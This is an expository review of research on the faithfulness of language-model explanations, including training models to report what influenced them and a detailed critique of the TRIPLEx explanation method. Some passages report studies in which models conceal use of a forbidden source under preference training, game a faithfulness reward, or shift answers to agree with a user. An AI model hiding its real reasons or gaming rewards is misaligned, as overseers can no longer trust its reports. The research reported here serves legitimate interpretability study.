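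Herrewijnen and colleagues leave simulatability out of their discussion because they consider it rooted in faithfulness and plausibility. This is a pity, because it withstands their objections better than the other measures do. It does partly reflect plausibility, since the predictors are also language models and may treat the same facts as relevant to a diagnosis as the explaining model does. A human reader who considers different facts relevant might get less from the same text.

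### Judging explanations by the decisions they support

Because faithfulness is hard to establish, Herrewijnen and colleagues propose that researchers also evaluate *actionability*, whether an explanation helps people make better decisions and act on them. For example, a language model could put a technical explanation, such as a list of token scores, into words that a non-expert understands. It could also give a doctor the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the decision to them. Several models could argue for different views before a group decides. Researchers would measure the benefit by comparing people's accuracy, speed and confidence with and without the explanations. The paper is an opinion piece and contains no such experiments.

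Herrewijnen and colleagues don't offer this as a substitute for faithfulness, and they write that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon". That seems right for some of these uses but too strong for others. If a model's explanation links a patient's symptoms to a rare disease, the doctor can check the link even if the symptoms weren't the model's real reason for mentioning the disease. But if an explanation attributes a rejected loan application to the applicant's debts, the applicant may spend a year paying them off, which will help only if the debts really affected the model's decision.

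## Training models to explain themselves more faithfully

Developers can't collect faithful explanations as training data the way they collect good translations, because whether an explanation is faithful depends on the model. In the story about Jordan, for example, "secretly" belongs in the explanation only if it changed that model's answer. Training makes this harder, because a word that decided the answer at the start may have no effect on the trained model.

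Researchers therefore take the training signal from the model's own behaviour. They change something, record the effect on the answer, and train the model to report that effect.

### Token scores as training targets

Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, built explanations out of token scores. They used two sizes of Tulu-2, a version of Llama 2 that follows instructions, and three tasks: the sentiment of tweets, NLI and the topic of news headlines. For each text, they replaced one word at a time with a placeholder and picked the word whose removal lowered the probability of the predicted label most. In "I hate waking up early", that might be "hate". This word became a training target in one of three styles:

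- *Attribution*: the model names the word.
- *Redaction*: the model rewrites the text with the placeholder in place of the word.
- *Counterfactual*: the model swaps the word for one that should change the label, as in "I love waking up early".

Doi and colleagues tested an explanation by editing the input based on it and running the model again. The explanation passed if the label changed. The table shows the share of the larger model's explanations that passed before and after training.

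| Style | Tweets | NLI | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | 0.140 → 0.255 | 0.177 → 0.299 | 0.185 → 0.281 |
| Redaction | 0.110 → 0.204 | 0.317 → 0.306 | 0.149 → 0.265 |
| Counterfactual | 0.303 → 0.595 | 0.243 → 0.192 | 0.049 → 0.417 |

Across both models, 15 of the 18 scores rose. Training on correct labels instead of explanations usually brought little or no improvement.

One-word explanations can't score much higher than this on some of these tasks. On tweets, only 34.2% of the smaller model's training targets passed the test themselves. Tweets have only two labels, so if masking the most influential word doesn't change the label, masking any other single word won't either. The smaller model went from 12.0% to 30.0% with attribution, close to the 34.2% limit.

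The model also learns any errors in the token scores. Deletion scores miss words that can stand in for each other, such as "superb" and "loved" in the same review, so an unimportant word may get the top score. The model would then learn to name that word as its reason. For attribution and redaction, the test could not reveal this mistake, because it masks words the same way the procedure that produced the targets does. The counterfactual test uses ordinary sentences, but "I love waking up early" would change the label given by almost any sentiment classifier, so a model can pass using its knowledge of English, without any information about its own behavior.

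Attribution transferred best to new tasks, while the other two styles mostly failed to transfer. After attribution training on tweets, the larger model's score rose by 0.072 on NLI and 0.044 on news topics. This training also improved redaction and counterfactual explanations of tweets. Doi and colleagues suggest that the model isn't relying on a fixed trick, since it named words like "hate" for tweets and "Iraq" or "Google" for news. That is weak evidence, because tweets and headlines contain different words anyway.

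### Rewarding a mention only when the word mattered

Cheah and colleagues don't write any explanations for the model to copy. They let it write its own, and reward it for mentioning an inserted factor if and only if the factor changed its answer:

$$r=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } M=I\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here I is 1 if the insertion changed the answer, and M is 1 if the explanation mentions it. For the question about Jordan, training works like this:

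1. Before training, the model answers the question with and without "secretly". Its answer changes from "to be helpful" to "to take credit", so I is 1.
2. During training, the model gets the question with "secretly" and the answer "to take credit", and writes 16 explanations.
3. A program searches each explanation for "secretly" or another form of the word. Explanations that contain it get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0.
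4. The training algorithm makes explanations with above-average rewards more probable and the others less probable. If 4 of the 16 mention the word, the average is 0.25, so those four are 0.75 above it and the other twelve are 0.25 below.

If "secretly" had made no difference, the same four explanations would have received 0 and the other twelve would have received 1. Half of the training examples contain an influential insertion and half do not, so a model that always or never mentions the insertion averages only 0.5.

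The insertions were either single words or hints that favour a wrong answer, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A". Cheah and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on e-SNLI and on questions about social situations. They measured Phi-CCT, the correlation between whether an insertion influenced the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it, on new questions from those datasets and on two datasets not used in training, ComVE and StrategyQA.

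| Model and insertion | Same datasets | Held-out datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, words | 0.048 → 0.536 | −0.073 → 0.070 |
| Llama, hints | 0.038 → 0.664 | 0.012 → 0.246 |
| Qwen, words | 0.210 → 0.404 | 0.069 → 0.093 |
| Qwen, hints | 0.058 → 0.607 | 0.048 → 0.691 |

The two best results, 0.664 and 0.691, come from different models, and both are for hints. With inserted words like "secretly", neither model scored above 0.1 on the held-out datasets. Hints are easier to report because they all follow a few templates, whereas an inserted word can be almost any adjective or adverb.

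Supervised training on yes-or-no questions about influence had taught the same two models to predict it, but when they had to explain an answer, they often wrote that the word had not affected it. How well they learned to predict influence is unclear because the paper contradicts itself. The text gives Llama a correlation of 0.664 on hints after supervised training, the same as its score with rewards, but the table of supervised results gives 0.271. For Qwen on hints, the table gives 0.592 on the datasets used for training and 0.132 on the held-out ones.

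The rewards also don't fully account for the model changing during training. Before training, Cheah and colleagues labelled which insertions were influential, and they did not update these labels as the model changed. They acknowledge that part of the improvement may come from the model's answers drifting towards the old labels, rather than from better explanations. Rechecking influence at every step would avoid this, and they propose doing so next.

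### Earning the reward without explaining the answer

Cheah and colleagues checked for two ways a model might game the reward. It could copy large parts of the question, so that the inserted word is bound to appear, but they found no significant increase in copying where the model correctly mentioned an influential word. It could also write less, to reduce the risk of mentioning something uninfluential. The explanations did get shorter, mainly when they didn't mention the insertion. The researchers call this a "risk-averse" strategy and warn that it may leave out context people need.

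Neither check covers explanations that mention the factor without admitting its influence, and some of the paper's own examples do this. In one, the premise describes a cyclist riding down the road, and the hypothesis is that he is fixing his bike. Qwen answers "no", but changes to "maybe" when the prompt adds that a colleague chose "maybe" (option C). After training, it argues that the premise doesn't mention any repairs, then adds, "The colleague's answer of C is correct." This explanation gets the full reward, although it presents the colleague's answer as one the model agrees with, not as the reason it changed its own.

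Searching for the inserted word can also miss a good explanation. Inserting "educated" before "people" in another hypothesis changed Qwen's answer from "yes" to "no". One trained version's explanation was that the premise gives no information about the people's "education level". This is what the inserted word changed, but the explanation got no reward because it did not contain "educated".

Ordinary preference training can make explanations less faithful. In *Truthful or Fabricated?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025) gave Llama 3.1 8B mathematics problems and a "math book" containing the solutions, which they told it not to use. A reward model, which predicts which responses people would prefer, gave high scores to correct answers but lower ones if the response admitted using the book, and it couldn't detect use that a response didn't mention. When the reward model picked the best of 16 responses,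 accuracy rose from 75.2% to 93.6%, while the share that acknowledged the book fell from 2.7% to 1.7%.

Another test used sentences in which the model had to choose "his" or "her" without relying on stereotypes about a profession. An explanation counted as unfaithful if the model gave the stereotypical answer only when the text included the profession, and the explanation didn't acknowledge the profession's influence. With one reward model, preference training raised the share of such explanations from 13.7% to 20.8%.

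To correct this, Ferreira and colleagues removed the forbidden information and ran the model again. If its answer changed, they added a sentence to the original response stating that the model had used the information, and the reward model scored the extended response. Training on these scores reduced the 20.8% to 10.7% or 12.3%, depending on when they added the sentence. The gains on the mathematics problems were small, and one version made the result slightly worse.

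The added sentence removes the advantage of hiding a forbidden source. But responses that already admitted using the source also got the sentence, so this method mostly discourages using the source and does less to reward honesty about it.

### Training against internal evidence

Changing the input shows that a word mattered, but not how. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) also trained models to predict the results of experiments on their internal vectors. For example, a model continues "Paris is the capital of" with "France". The researchers replace some of its internal vectors at one word with those from "Rome is the capital of" and run the rest of the model, which may change the output, perhaps to "Italy". A copy of the model learns to predict whether the output changes and what it becomes.

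They did the same with multiple-choice questions that contain a line such as "Hint: A". The copy had to predict what the model would answer without the hint. The table shows how often the prediction was completely right when the model under study was Qwen3 8B.

| Model that predicts | Replaced vectors | Removed hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
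| Qwen3 8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

Qwen had an advantage over Llama when both were trained on the same data, a comparison that Cheah and colleagues' experiment lacked. The hint results are the cleaner evidence, because the question in the other task includes one of Qwen's internal vectors, which a copy of Qwen is naturally better suited to read.

Even so, the advantage doesn't require insight into how the model works. A copy of Qwen can answer the question much as Qwen would without the hint, because it has the same knowledge. In a third task, models described what kind of text activates a given direction in Llama 3.1 8B's vectors. The older Llama 3 8B did about as well as Llama 3.1 8B itself, which suggests that having similar internal vectors matters more than being the same model.

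Li and colleagues avoid the problem of a changing model by keeping the original fixed and training only a copy. They acknowledge that this is self-explanation only in a loose sense, because the copy describes the original model, not itself after training. Its outputs are also short statements about the result of an experiment, not reasons for an answer. As with Doi and colleagues' token scores, the copy learns any errors in the underlying experiments, and Li and colleagues advise checking its statements with more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

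*Self-Interpretability* (2025) trains a model to make choices, such as which of two flats to buy, using a fixed weight for each attribute, and then asks the model how heavily it weighs each one. If the model has adopted the trained weights, they are the correct answers against which its reports can be checked. This method works only for preferences that were deliberately trained into the model.

### How far the training carries over

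A model that learns to report teachers' opinions may have learned a general habit of stating what influenced it, or only a rule about opinions in prompts. Cheah and colleagues tested each model on the type of insertion it had not been trained on. In their table, Llama scored 0.178 when trained on hints and tested on inserted words, but 0.057 in the other direction, hardly different from the untrained model's 0.038. In their text, they attribute the 0.178 to the model trained on inserted words and tested on hints, and take it as a sign of an abstract rule linking influence to disclosure. Qwen showed no clear transfer in either direction on the same datasets.

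The best evidence on this question comes from *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026). A second model reads the chain of thought and predicts how the first would answer without the hint. The chain of thought counts as faithful if the prediction is right, so the reward doesn't depend on a particular word. A chain of thought that merely agreed with the colleague would be less likely to pass, because the second model has to work out that the first would otherwise have said "no". When a chain of thought fails, the first model rewrites it to state the hint's influence, and the researchers train on the rewritten version if it passes.

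In one test, a woman asks whether it was wrong to eat the last doughnut, which her husband had been saving, and adds that she thinks it wasn't. After training, gpt-oss-120b argues that eating it was inconsiderate, then writes, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective." On NLI questions, the second model detected 12% of the cases in which a hint changed the answer before training and 87% after. After training, it raised false alarms in under 3% of the other cases.

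This training carried over to other datasets and to kinds of hints the model had not seen. For Qwen3-235B, Hase and Potts measured the geometric mean of how often the reader detects a hint's influence and how often it correctly finds none. On unseen hints, this mean rose from 35% to 70%. But for hints *against* an option, such as a code comment that marks it as incorrect, it rose only from 53% to 57%. Hase and Potts suspect that the models have trouble with negation.

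The improvement in predictions was also much smaller, about two percentage points, for ordinary related questions, such as asking for the "least" instead of the "most" of something. On two of the four datasets, this gain came from answers that were easier to predict even without the chain of thought. Training on hints did not help with related questions, nor did training on related questions help with hints.

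Success on one kind of change is therefore good evidence only for that kind and close variants of it. Models can learn to report a hint that tells them what to answer, but they may still not report that an applicant's religion affected a loan decision, since no sentence in the application recommends an answer. A bank would have to test for that directly. It should also keep some kinds of changes out of training and use them for testing, because a model trained to pass a hint test will pass it whether or not its other explanations have improved.

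## How TRIPLEx turns a prediction into weighted triples

TRIPLEx extracts facts from the input, replaces some of their words using a dictionary, and reruns the model to check that the label stays the same. Unlike a self-explanation, it doesn't rely on a text generator, which the reader would have to trust even after it was trained for faithfulness.

Setzu and colleagues wanted each explanation to be readable without the input and to act as a *surrogate* for it, so that the model gives the same label when it receives the explanation instead, a property called *label coherence*. TRIPLEx works on classifiers fine-tuned for NLI, text classification, or semantic text similarity (rating how close two texts are in meaning). It makes the facts more general for NLI and replaces words with synonyms for the other two tasks. Setzu and colleagues compare this to how people reason by abstraction and by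 similarity.

They also expect a human-written dictionary to make the explanations more commonsense. That is an argument for plausibility, since the dictionary lists a mouse as a rodent whether or not the model has learned this. They cite an earlier NLI system by Silva, Freitas and Handschuh (2019) that adds facts from a knowledge base to the premise and hypothesis before predicting, so the added knowledge can affect the label, but TRIPLEx uses its dictionary only after the model has predicted.

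In the doctoral thesis *Opening the Black Box*, Setzu (2022) classes TRIPLEx as a *local* method, which explains a single prediction. The thesis also presents two methods for combining local explanations into an explanation of a whole model, but TRIPLEx doesn't attempt this.

### The steps of the algorithm

For an NLI prediction, the algorithm runs as follows:

1. Run the model on the premise and hypothesis, and record the label.
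2. Extract a set of triples from the premise.
3. Look up more general terms for the entities in the triples.
4. Build candidate explanations by replacing entities with these terms.
5. Run the model on each candidate, and measure how far the candidate is from the original triples.
6. Discard the candidates that get a different label, and choose the farthest of the rest.
7. Score each triple in the chosen candidate by its attention weights with the hypothesis.

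For text classification and similarity, TRIPLEx extracts triples from the whole input, uses synonyms in step 3, and scores the triples against the whole input in step 7.

### Extracting triples

*Open information extraction* turns sentences into triples without a fixed list of relations. The predicate can be any phrase from the sentence, such as "fed with". Setzu and colleagues use three extraction programs, OpenIE, OllIE and ClausIE, and remove duplicate triples.

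The TRIPLEx paper gives (mice, fed with, wine) and (mice, fed with, red wine) as OpenIE's output for "Mice fed with red wine lived longer despite a fatty diet". This sentence is the hypothesis in the paper's example, but for NLI the algorithm extracts triples only from the premise. It does not change the hypothesis because the goal is to find the most general premise that still gets the same label with that hypothesis.

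The two triples contain nearly the same fact, and both leave out that the mice lived longer. An extractor therefore limits what an explanation can contain, just as a text generator does. The extractor's omissions are easier to spot, though, because a reader with the sentence can compare it with the triples.

### Finding more general words

WordNet is a dictionary that groups words into concepts and links each concept to more general ones, called *hypernyms*. Setzu and colleagues write hyper(c, γ) for the top γ hypernyms one level above concept c. TRIPLEx looks these up, then looks up their hypernyms, and so on for up to K levels.

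In the TRIPLEx illustration, "cat" leads to "feline" and "quadruped", which lead to "mammal" and "living being". In the actual WordNet entry, the only direct hypernym of "cat" (the animal) is "feline", whose own hypernym is "carnivore".

If every concept had γ hypernyms, each entity in a triple would have

$$1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots+\gamma^K$$

options, including the original word. With three hypernyms per level and two levels, that is 1 + 3 + 9 = 13 options. Five entities then give 13⁵, or 371,293, combinations, and each one needs a run of the model. At 100 runs per second, explaining one prediction would take about an hour. Setzu and colleagues don't specify whether TRIPLEx tries every combination.

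In practice there would usually be far fewer combinations, because most WordNet concepts have only one direct hypernym. With one per level, an entity has three options and five entities have 3⁵ = 243 combinations. A larger γ makes more difference if the search covers several senses of a word. WordNet lists "mouse" as a rodent, a bruise around the eye, a timid person and a computer device, so its hypernyms one level up could be "rodent", "bruise", "person" and "electronic device". Setzu and colleagues rank hypernyms by "likelihood" but don't define the term. If it means how common a word is in general, the search could easily pick the wrong sense.

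The distance between a candidate and the original triples is the total number of levels that its entities have moved:

$$d_H(C)=\sum_{(c_i,c'_i)\in C} d_h(c_i,c'_i)$$

Here C is the set of pairs of an original concept $c_i$ and its replacement $c'_i$, and $d_h$ is the number of levels between them. Replacing only "cat" with "carnivore" gives a distance of 2. The amount of meaning lost varies from level to level. Going from "red wine" to "wine" loses the colour and going from "substance" to "matter" loses almost nothing, but both count as 1.

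It is less clear how distance should work for synonyms, since WordNet puts them in the same concept, with no levels between them. Setzu and colleagues say only that the procedure is analogous. If the procedure counts successive replacements, choosing the farthest candidate could change the meaning. "Picture" is a synonym of "film" in one sense and of "painting" in another, so replacing "film" with "picture" and then "picture" with "painting" can turn a negative review of a film into a negative review of a painting. The classifier would probably still output "negative", so the candidate would pass the label check.

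### The mice premise, worked by hand

The premise begins "Mice given a substance found in red wine lived longer despite a fatty diet", and the model has predicted that it entails the hypothesis about mice fed with red wine. Suppose the extractor returns these triples:

- (mice, given, substance)
- (substance, found in, red wine)
- (mice, lived longer despite, fatty diet)

They contain four entities. WordNet has no entry for "fatty diet", so the search looks up "diet" and keeps "fatty". With one chain of hypernyms for each entity, the options are:

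| Original | One level up | Two levels up |
|---|---|---|
| mice | rodents | placental mammals |
| substance | matter | physical entity |
| red wine | wine | alcohol |
| diet | fare | food |

Each of the four entities has three options, which gives 81 combinations if "mice" and "substance" change in the same way in both of their triples. The labels come from an invented classifier that outputs "neutral" if "mice" has become "placental mammals" or "red wine" has become "alcohol", and "entailment" otherwise. The table shows six of the 81 combinations.

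| Mice | Substance | Red wine | Diet | Distance | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mice | substance | red wine | diet | 0 | entailment |
| rodents | substance | wine | diet | 2 | entailment |
| placental mammals | substance | red wine | diet | 2 | neutral |
| rodents | physical entity | wine | food | 6 | entailment |
| mice | physical entity | alcohol | food | 6 | neutral |
| placental mammals | physical entity | alcohol | food | 8 | neutral |

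Of the 81 combinations, 36 keep the label. The farthest of these has a distance of 6, so the explanation is:

- (rodents, given, physical entity)
- (physical entity, found in, wine)
- (rodents, lived longer despite, fatty food)

A user who compares this with the premise can see that the classifier's prediction did not depend on the wine being red. But "given physical entity" is less helpful than "given substance", and TRIPLEx selects it only because it is two levels higher. The user also can't see that "alcohol" would have changed the label, because the algorithm discards every candidate that changes it.

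A real classifier might not accept "rodents" as readily as the invented one. According to *Semantic Abstraction for Natural Language Inference (2026)*, the label is usually entailment when the premise contains a specific word and the hypothesis a more general one, such as "dog" and "animal", and usually neutral when the general word is in the premise instead. TRIPLEx creates pairs of the second kind because it makes the premise more general and leaves the hypothesis unchanged. For example, if rodents lived longer, it doesn't follow that mice did, unless "rodents" means rodents in general.

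An accurate classifier should therefore often switch from "entailment" to "neutral" when TRIPLEx generalises a word that the hypothesis also contains. It should be less sensitive to a change from "substance" to "matter", since the hypothesis mentions neither. The words that stay specific in the explanation can be a clue to what the label depends on. For a neutral prediction, generalising the premise should rarely change the label, so the chosen triples may be very vague even if the classifier works well.

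### What the label check guarantees

Setzu and colleagues say that TRIPLEx explanations predict the label correctly "by construction". The algorithm returns only candidates that have passed the label check, so testing again whether they keep the label would add nothing. This is an advantage over free-text rationales, which may lead the model to a different label when used as input.

The check is similar to a sufficiency test on token scores, but it compares only the labels instead of measuring how far the label's probability falls. If the probability of "entailment" falls from 0.99 to 0.40 and the other two labels get 0.35 and 0.25, the candidate still passes, although the classifier is much less certain. Recording the probability too would take almost no extra computation, because the model already calculates it.

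The comparison is harder to apply to similarity tasks, because their datasets often contain ratings of text pairs on a scale, such as 0 to 5. Two runs of a model will rarely give exactly the same number, so anyone using the algorithm has to round the scores or choose a tolerance, neither of which it specifies.

The pseudocode also leaves out a detail that matters for NLI. It computes a candidate's label as

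$$\tilde y=f(\tilde e)$$

where f is the model and $\tilde e$ is the candidate, but an NLI model needs a hypothesis too. Since the aim is to preserve the relationship between premise and hypothesis, the candidate presumably takes the place of the premise and the model receives the original hypothesis with it. In the notation of the first step, that would be $f(\tilde e,h)$, with h the hypothesis.

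TRIPLEx also does not specify how the triples become text for the model. A program could join them with full stops, commas or a special token, and the classifier's prediction might depend on which is used. "Rodents given physical entity" is unlike the ordinary sentences the model was trained on, so the model may stop predicting the original label for some candidates because of their grammar.

The pseudocode doesn't cover the case where no candidate keeps the label. The list of surviving candidates is then empty, so there is no farthest one to choose.

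This can happen even with the mice premise. The crude rule predicts entailment when more than three quarters of the hypothesis's words occur in the premise. The full premise contains nine of the eleven words, or 82%. The extracted triples contain only eight, or 73%, because the extractor dropped the word "a", so the rule doesn't predict entailment for the original triples. Replacing "mice", "red wine" or "diet" lowers the count further, and replacing "substance" doesn't change it, so the rule doesn't predict entailment for any of the 81 combinations.

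An implementation could return the original triples in this case, but the explanation would no longer be label coherent. It would be better to report the failure, because the user would then learn that the classifier depends on something in the premise that the triples don't contain.

A few other lines of the pseudocode can't be meant literally. The program looks up the hypernyms and stores them, but doesn't pass them to the function that builds the candidates. The lookup function is written to take a premise and hypothesis and select the first, but the main program gives it the list of triples, so a literal implementation would expand only the first triple. These errors are easy to correct, but two programmers could correct them differently and get different explanations for the same prediction.

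### Scoring the triples by attention

The last step ranks the triples in the chosen explanation. For NLI, TRIPLEx adds up the attention weights between the tokens of a triple, $T_e$, and the tokens of the hypothesis, $T_x$:

$$\alpha(T_e,T_x)=\frac{\sum_{a\in T_e,\;b\in T_x}\alpha(a,b)}{|T_e|+|T_x|}$$

The result is the triple's *alignment score*, which Setzu and colleagues describe as optional. They cite Jain and Wallace and accept that attention weights are not an explanation in themselves. They use the weights only as a sign of which parts of the explanation and the hypothesis belong together.

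The formula favours long triples. It adds up one weight for every pair of tokens, so the number of weights is the product of the two lengths, but it divides the total by the sum of the lengths. Suppose that in the mice example each word is one token, so the hypothesis has 11 tokens, and every attention weight is 0.02.

| Triple | Tokens | Sum of weights | Alignment score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (rodents, given, physical entity) | 4 | 0.88 | 0.059 |
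| (physical entity, found in, wine) | 5 | 1.10 | 0.069 |
| (rodents, lived longer despite, fatty food) | 6 | 1.32 | 0.078 |

The weights are all equal, so the ranking depends only on length. Dividing by the product of the lengths would give each triple 0.02, the average weight.

It is also unclear which run of the model the weights come from. The definition refers to two tokens in the original input, but the original premise doesn't contain "rodents". A program could use the weights from the run on the chosen candidate, which does contain "rodents", but the scores would then describe how the model processed the explanation rather than the premise. It could instead trace "rodents" back to "mice" and use the weights from the first run. The formula also doesn't specify the direction of attention, and the weight from "wine" to "longer" generally differs from the weight from "longer" to "wine".

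A user must also choose a layer l and a head h. The example in Setzu and colleagues' software loads the base version of DeBERTa, which has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so the same explanation can have 144 different sets of scores. Scripts published with the software rank heads by how much attention they put on the words that people highlighted in e-SNLI. As with ExpNet, this rewards plausibility, and a head that tracks a crude shortcut in the model would probably rank low.

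### What the released software returns

Setzu and colleagues have also released TRIPLEx as a Python package. A catalogue record by Setzu lists all three tasks, but the documentation describes the package as focused on NLI. The user passes in a premise, a hypothesis and two settings, `depth=2` and `max_perturbations_per_token=3`, which seem to correspond to K and γ. If the second setting limits a word's replacements in total rather than at each level, each word has only four options, and five words would give 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations instead of 371,293.

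The documented example uses a premise about the death of Dana Reeve, widow of the actor Christopher Reeve, and the hypothesis "Christopher Reeve had an accident." It loads the general pre-trained DeBERTa, which has no layer that outputs NLI labels, so a user who wants to explain an NLI prediction would presumably need to load a fine-tuned classifier instead.

The software's output also differs from that of the paper's algorithm. The algorithm returns a single explanation with its alignment scores, while the software returns two lists, and the example prints the first three items of each. The items are *deterministic finite-state automata of hypernyms*. Such an automaton is a set of states connected by labelled steps, where each label leads from a given state to at most one next state. Each item also records the replacements that led to it, so a user can see what changed.

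The first list contains the explanations and the second contains "counterfactual" ones. The documentation doesn't define "counterfactual", but it would usually mean sets of triples for which the model's label changes. In the mice example, the second list would then include the candidates with "alcohol" or "placental mammals", which the paper's algorithm discards.

The counterfactuals could be more informative than the explanation itself. If changing "wine" to "alcohol" switches the label from "entailment" to "neutral" while everything else stays the same, the classifier's output on these triples depends on that word. The nearest counterfactuals are the most useful, because a candidate with four replaced words doesn't show which replacement changed the label. It therefore helps to look for two candidates, one from each list, that differ in a single word.

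## What TRIPLEx's triples show about the model, and what they do not

Setzu and colleagues ran TRIPLEx on six datasets to test whether its explanations are short and resemble the text they replace. They describe the approach as "faithful to the model", but they did not test this. The only evidence for it is that the model gives the triples the same label as the original text, which is weaker evidence than it may seem.

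### Length, similarity and fluency

| Dataset | Task | Examples | Published model score |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | NLI | 276 | 93.0 |
| MNLI | NLI on many kinds of text | 9,814 | 91.4 |
| AXg | NLI pairs that test for gender bias | 355 | 92.7 |
| AXb | NLI pairs that test particular features of language | 1,103 | 53.2 |
| Amazon reviews | positive or negative | 2,530 | 92.8 |
| STS | text similarity | 1,004 | 92.9 |

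The scores are accuracies, except for AXb, where the score is a correlation between predicted and correct labels (100 is perfect and 0 is chance). Setzu and colleagues took the scores from a public leaderboard and earlier papers, so they may not be for the exact models that TRIPLEx explained. The model was DeBERTa for every dataset except the Amazon reviews. For those, they used a transformer they credit to a 2013 paper, but transformers were introduced in 2017, so it is unclear which model it was.

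TRIPLEx uses three measures and plots the results as curves that run from the lowest value to the highest. It gives no averages, so the curves show only rough trends.

*Relative length* is the number of characters in the explanation divided by the number in the original text. Most of each curve rises steadily, but a few explanations are very long, some longer than the text they replace. This happens when the premise is short, when the replacement words are long, or when the extractor splits one phrase into several triples. For example, it might turn "small grey mouse" into (mouse, is, small) and (mouse, is, grey). The Amazon reviews are longer, and their triples were less repetitive.

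Setzu and colleagues also removed triples in order of their alignment scores. The explanations became much shorter, and they concluded that high-scoring triples tend to be simpler. But removing any triple shortens an explanation. Comparing the average length of high-scoring and low-scoring triples would have been a better test.

The TRIPLEx paper measures *similarity* with SentenceBERT, a model that turns a text into a single vector. It computes the cosine between the vectors of the explanation and the input, and between those of the explanation and the tokens that integrated gradients highlighted. Most of the similarities were positive. The paper takes similarity to the input as a sign that the triples keep its information, and similarity to the highlighted tokens as a sign that the triples are relevant to the prediction.

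Neither conclusion follows, because the triples and the highlighted tokens come from the same text. Phrases picked at random from a text about rubbish in Cairo would also be about rubbish in Cairo, and would probably have a positive similarity to both the triples and the highlighted tokens. Without a comparison to random phrases, the curves can't show that the triples contain what the model used.

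*Perplexity* measures how natural a text is according to a language model, in this case GPT-2:

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\left(-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(t_i\mid t_{<i})\right)$$

where $t_1,\dots,t_n$ are the tokens of the text. If GPT-2 gave every token a probability of 1/50, the perplexity would be 50, and a more predictable text would have a lower value. The explanations had about the same perplexity as the original texts. Setzu and colleagues expected this because they extract the triples from the text "with minimum intervention". That is a little surprising for an algorithm that looks for the most distant replacements it can find. It may mean that the replacements usually change few words, and that most of the explanation comes from the extractor.

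TRIPLEx uses triples partly so that people can understand them without the text. The paper leaves human evaluation for future work, so it is unknown whether people understand them this way.

### The missing 10,000 tonnes

The paper's example of a TRIPLEx explanation has a long premise about Cairo and the hypothesis "15 million tonnes of rubbish are produced daily in Cairo." According to the premise, Cairo has some 15 million people, who produce about 10,000 tonnes of rubbish per day. The label is therefore "contradiction". TRIPLEx returned five triples:

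| Rank | Triple | Alignment score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4000 tonnes, are, left) | 0.057 |
| 2 | (Cairo, is home to, some 15 million people) | 0.050 |
| 3 | (people, are in, poor neighborhood) | 0.046 |
| 4 | (finance, is in, waste sector) | 0.043 |
| 5 | (government, encourage, finance in waste sector) | 0.041 |

None of them contains the 10,000 tonnes, the one figure in the premise that directly contradicts the hypothesis.

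The top triple does not strictly contradict the hypothesis on its own, although Setzu and colleagues write that it appears to. The 4,000 tonnes are an estimate of the waste left uncollected each day, and a city could produce 15 million tonnes and collect all but 4,000. The triple also leaves out that the figure is a daily estimate of waste.

The other triples also lose information. In the premise, the government "has tried hard to encourage" private investment, but in the triple it simply encourages finance. In the sentence about poor neighbourhoods, the people there suffer most, but the triple includes only that people are there. The fourth triple repeats part of the fifth.

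The paper's measures would not have revealed that the 10,000 tonnes figure was missing. The explanation does well on length because its triples have 28 words and the premise has 126. Including the figure would have made it do slightly worse on that measure.

Cosine similarity is also poor at detecting changes in numbers. Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, wrote 1,000 questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?", each with two answers that differ only in a number. Across 13 models that turn texts into vectors, the question's vector was closer to the correct answer's vector 54% of the time on average, when guessing would give 50%. With four-digit numbers, accuracy was at chance. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) compared numbers directly. For 19 of 24 such models, the similarity between two numbers depended more on their spelling than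 on their size.

It may be easier to notice that a figure is missing than to compare two figures. Still, a triple about "4000 tonnes" could make up for much of the similarity the explanation lost when the extractor dropped "10,000 tonnes".

### Does the top triple matter most?

The alignment score is the total attention between triple and hypothesis divided by the sum of their lengths rather than the product, so it favours long triples. We can estimate the size of this effect in the Cairo example.

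If each word is one token, the hypothesis has 10 tokens and the triple about Cairo's population has 8. The triple's score of 0.050 then corresponds to a total weight of 0.050 × 18 = 0.90, or an average of about 0.011 for each of the 80 pairs of tokens. The same calculation gives 0.020 for the triple about the 4,000 tonnes, 0.014 for the one about people in poor neighbourhoods, 0.013 for the one about finance in the waste sector and just under 0.011 for the one about the government. Ranked by average weight, the population triple falls from second place to fourth. The triple about the 4,000 tonnes stays first, so at least that result isn't due to the triple's length.

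The triple's high attention weight is not evidence that the 4,000 tonnes drove the prediction. Raw attention weights are an unreliable guide to what matters to a prediction, and they are never negative, so a triple that counts against the label can rank as high as one that supports it. The weight may also be high because "tonnes" appears in both the triple and the hypothesis. Setzu and colleagues don't specify which head and layer the scores came from.

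### How much a retained label proves

With three equally likely labels, even a random label would pass TRIPLEx's label check one time in three. With two labels, as for the Amazon reviews, it would pass half the time. TRIPLEx also gets many attempts. If ten candidates received random and independent labels, the probability that at least one matches would be

$$1-\left(\tfrac23\right)^{10}\approx 0.98$$

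Real candidates share most of their words, so their labels are far from independent, and the search helps less than it would if they were independent. But the more candidates there are, the less surprising it is that one passes.

An unchanged label is strong evidence that the triples contain the facts the model used only if the label would probably have changed without those facts. Suppose the label stays the same 90% of the time when the triples contain those facts, and 60% of the time when they don't. Someone who was 50% confident that the triples contained them should become 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6), or 60%, confident after seeing the label stay the same.

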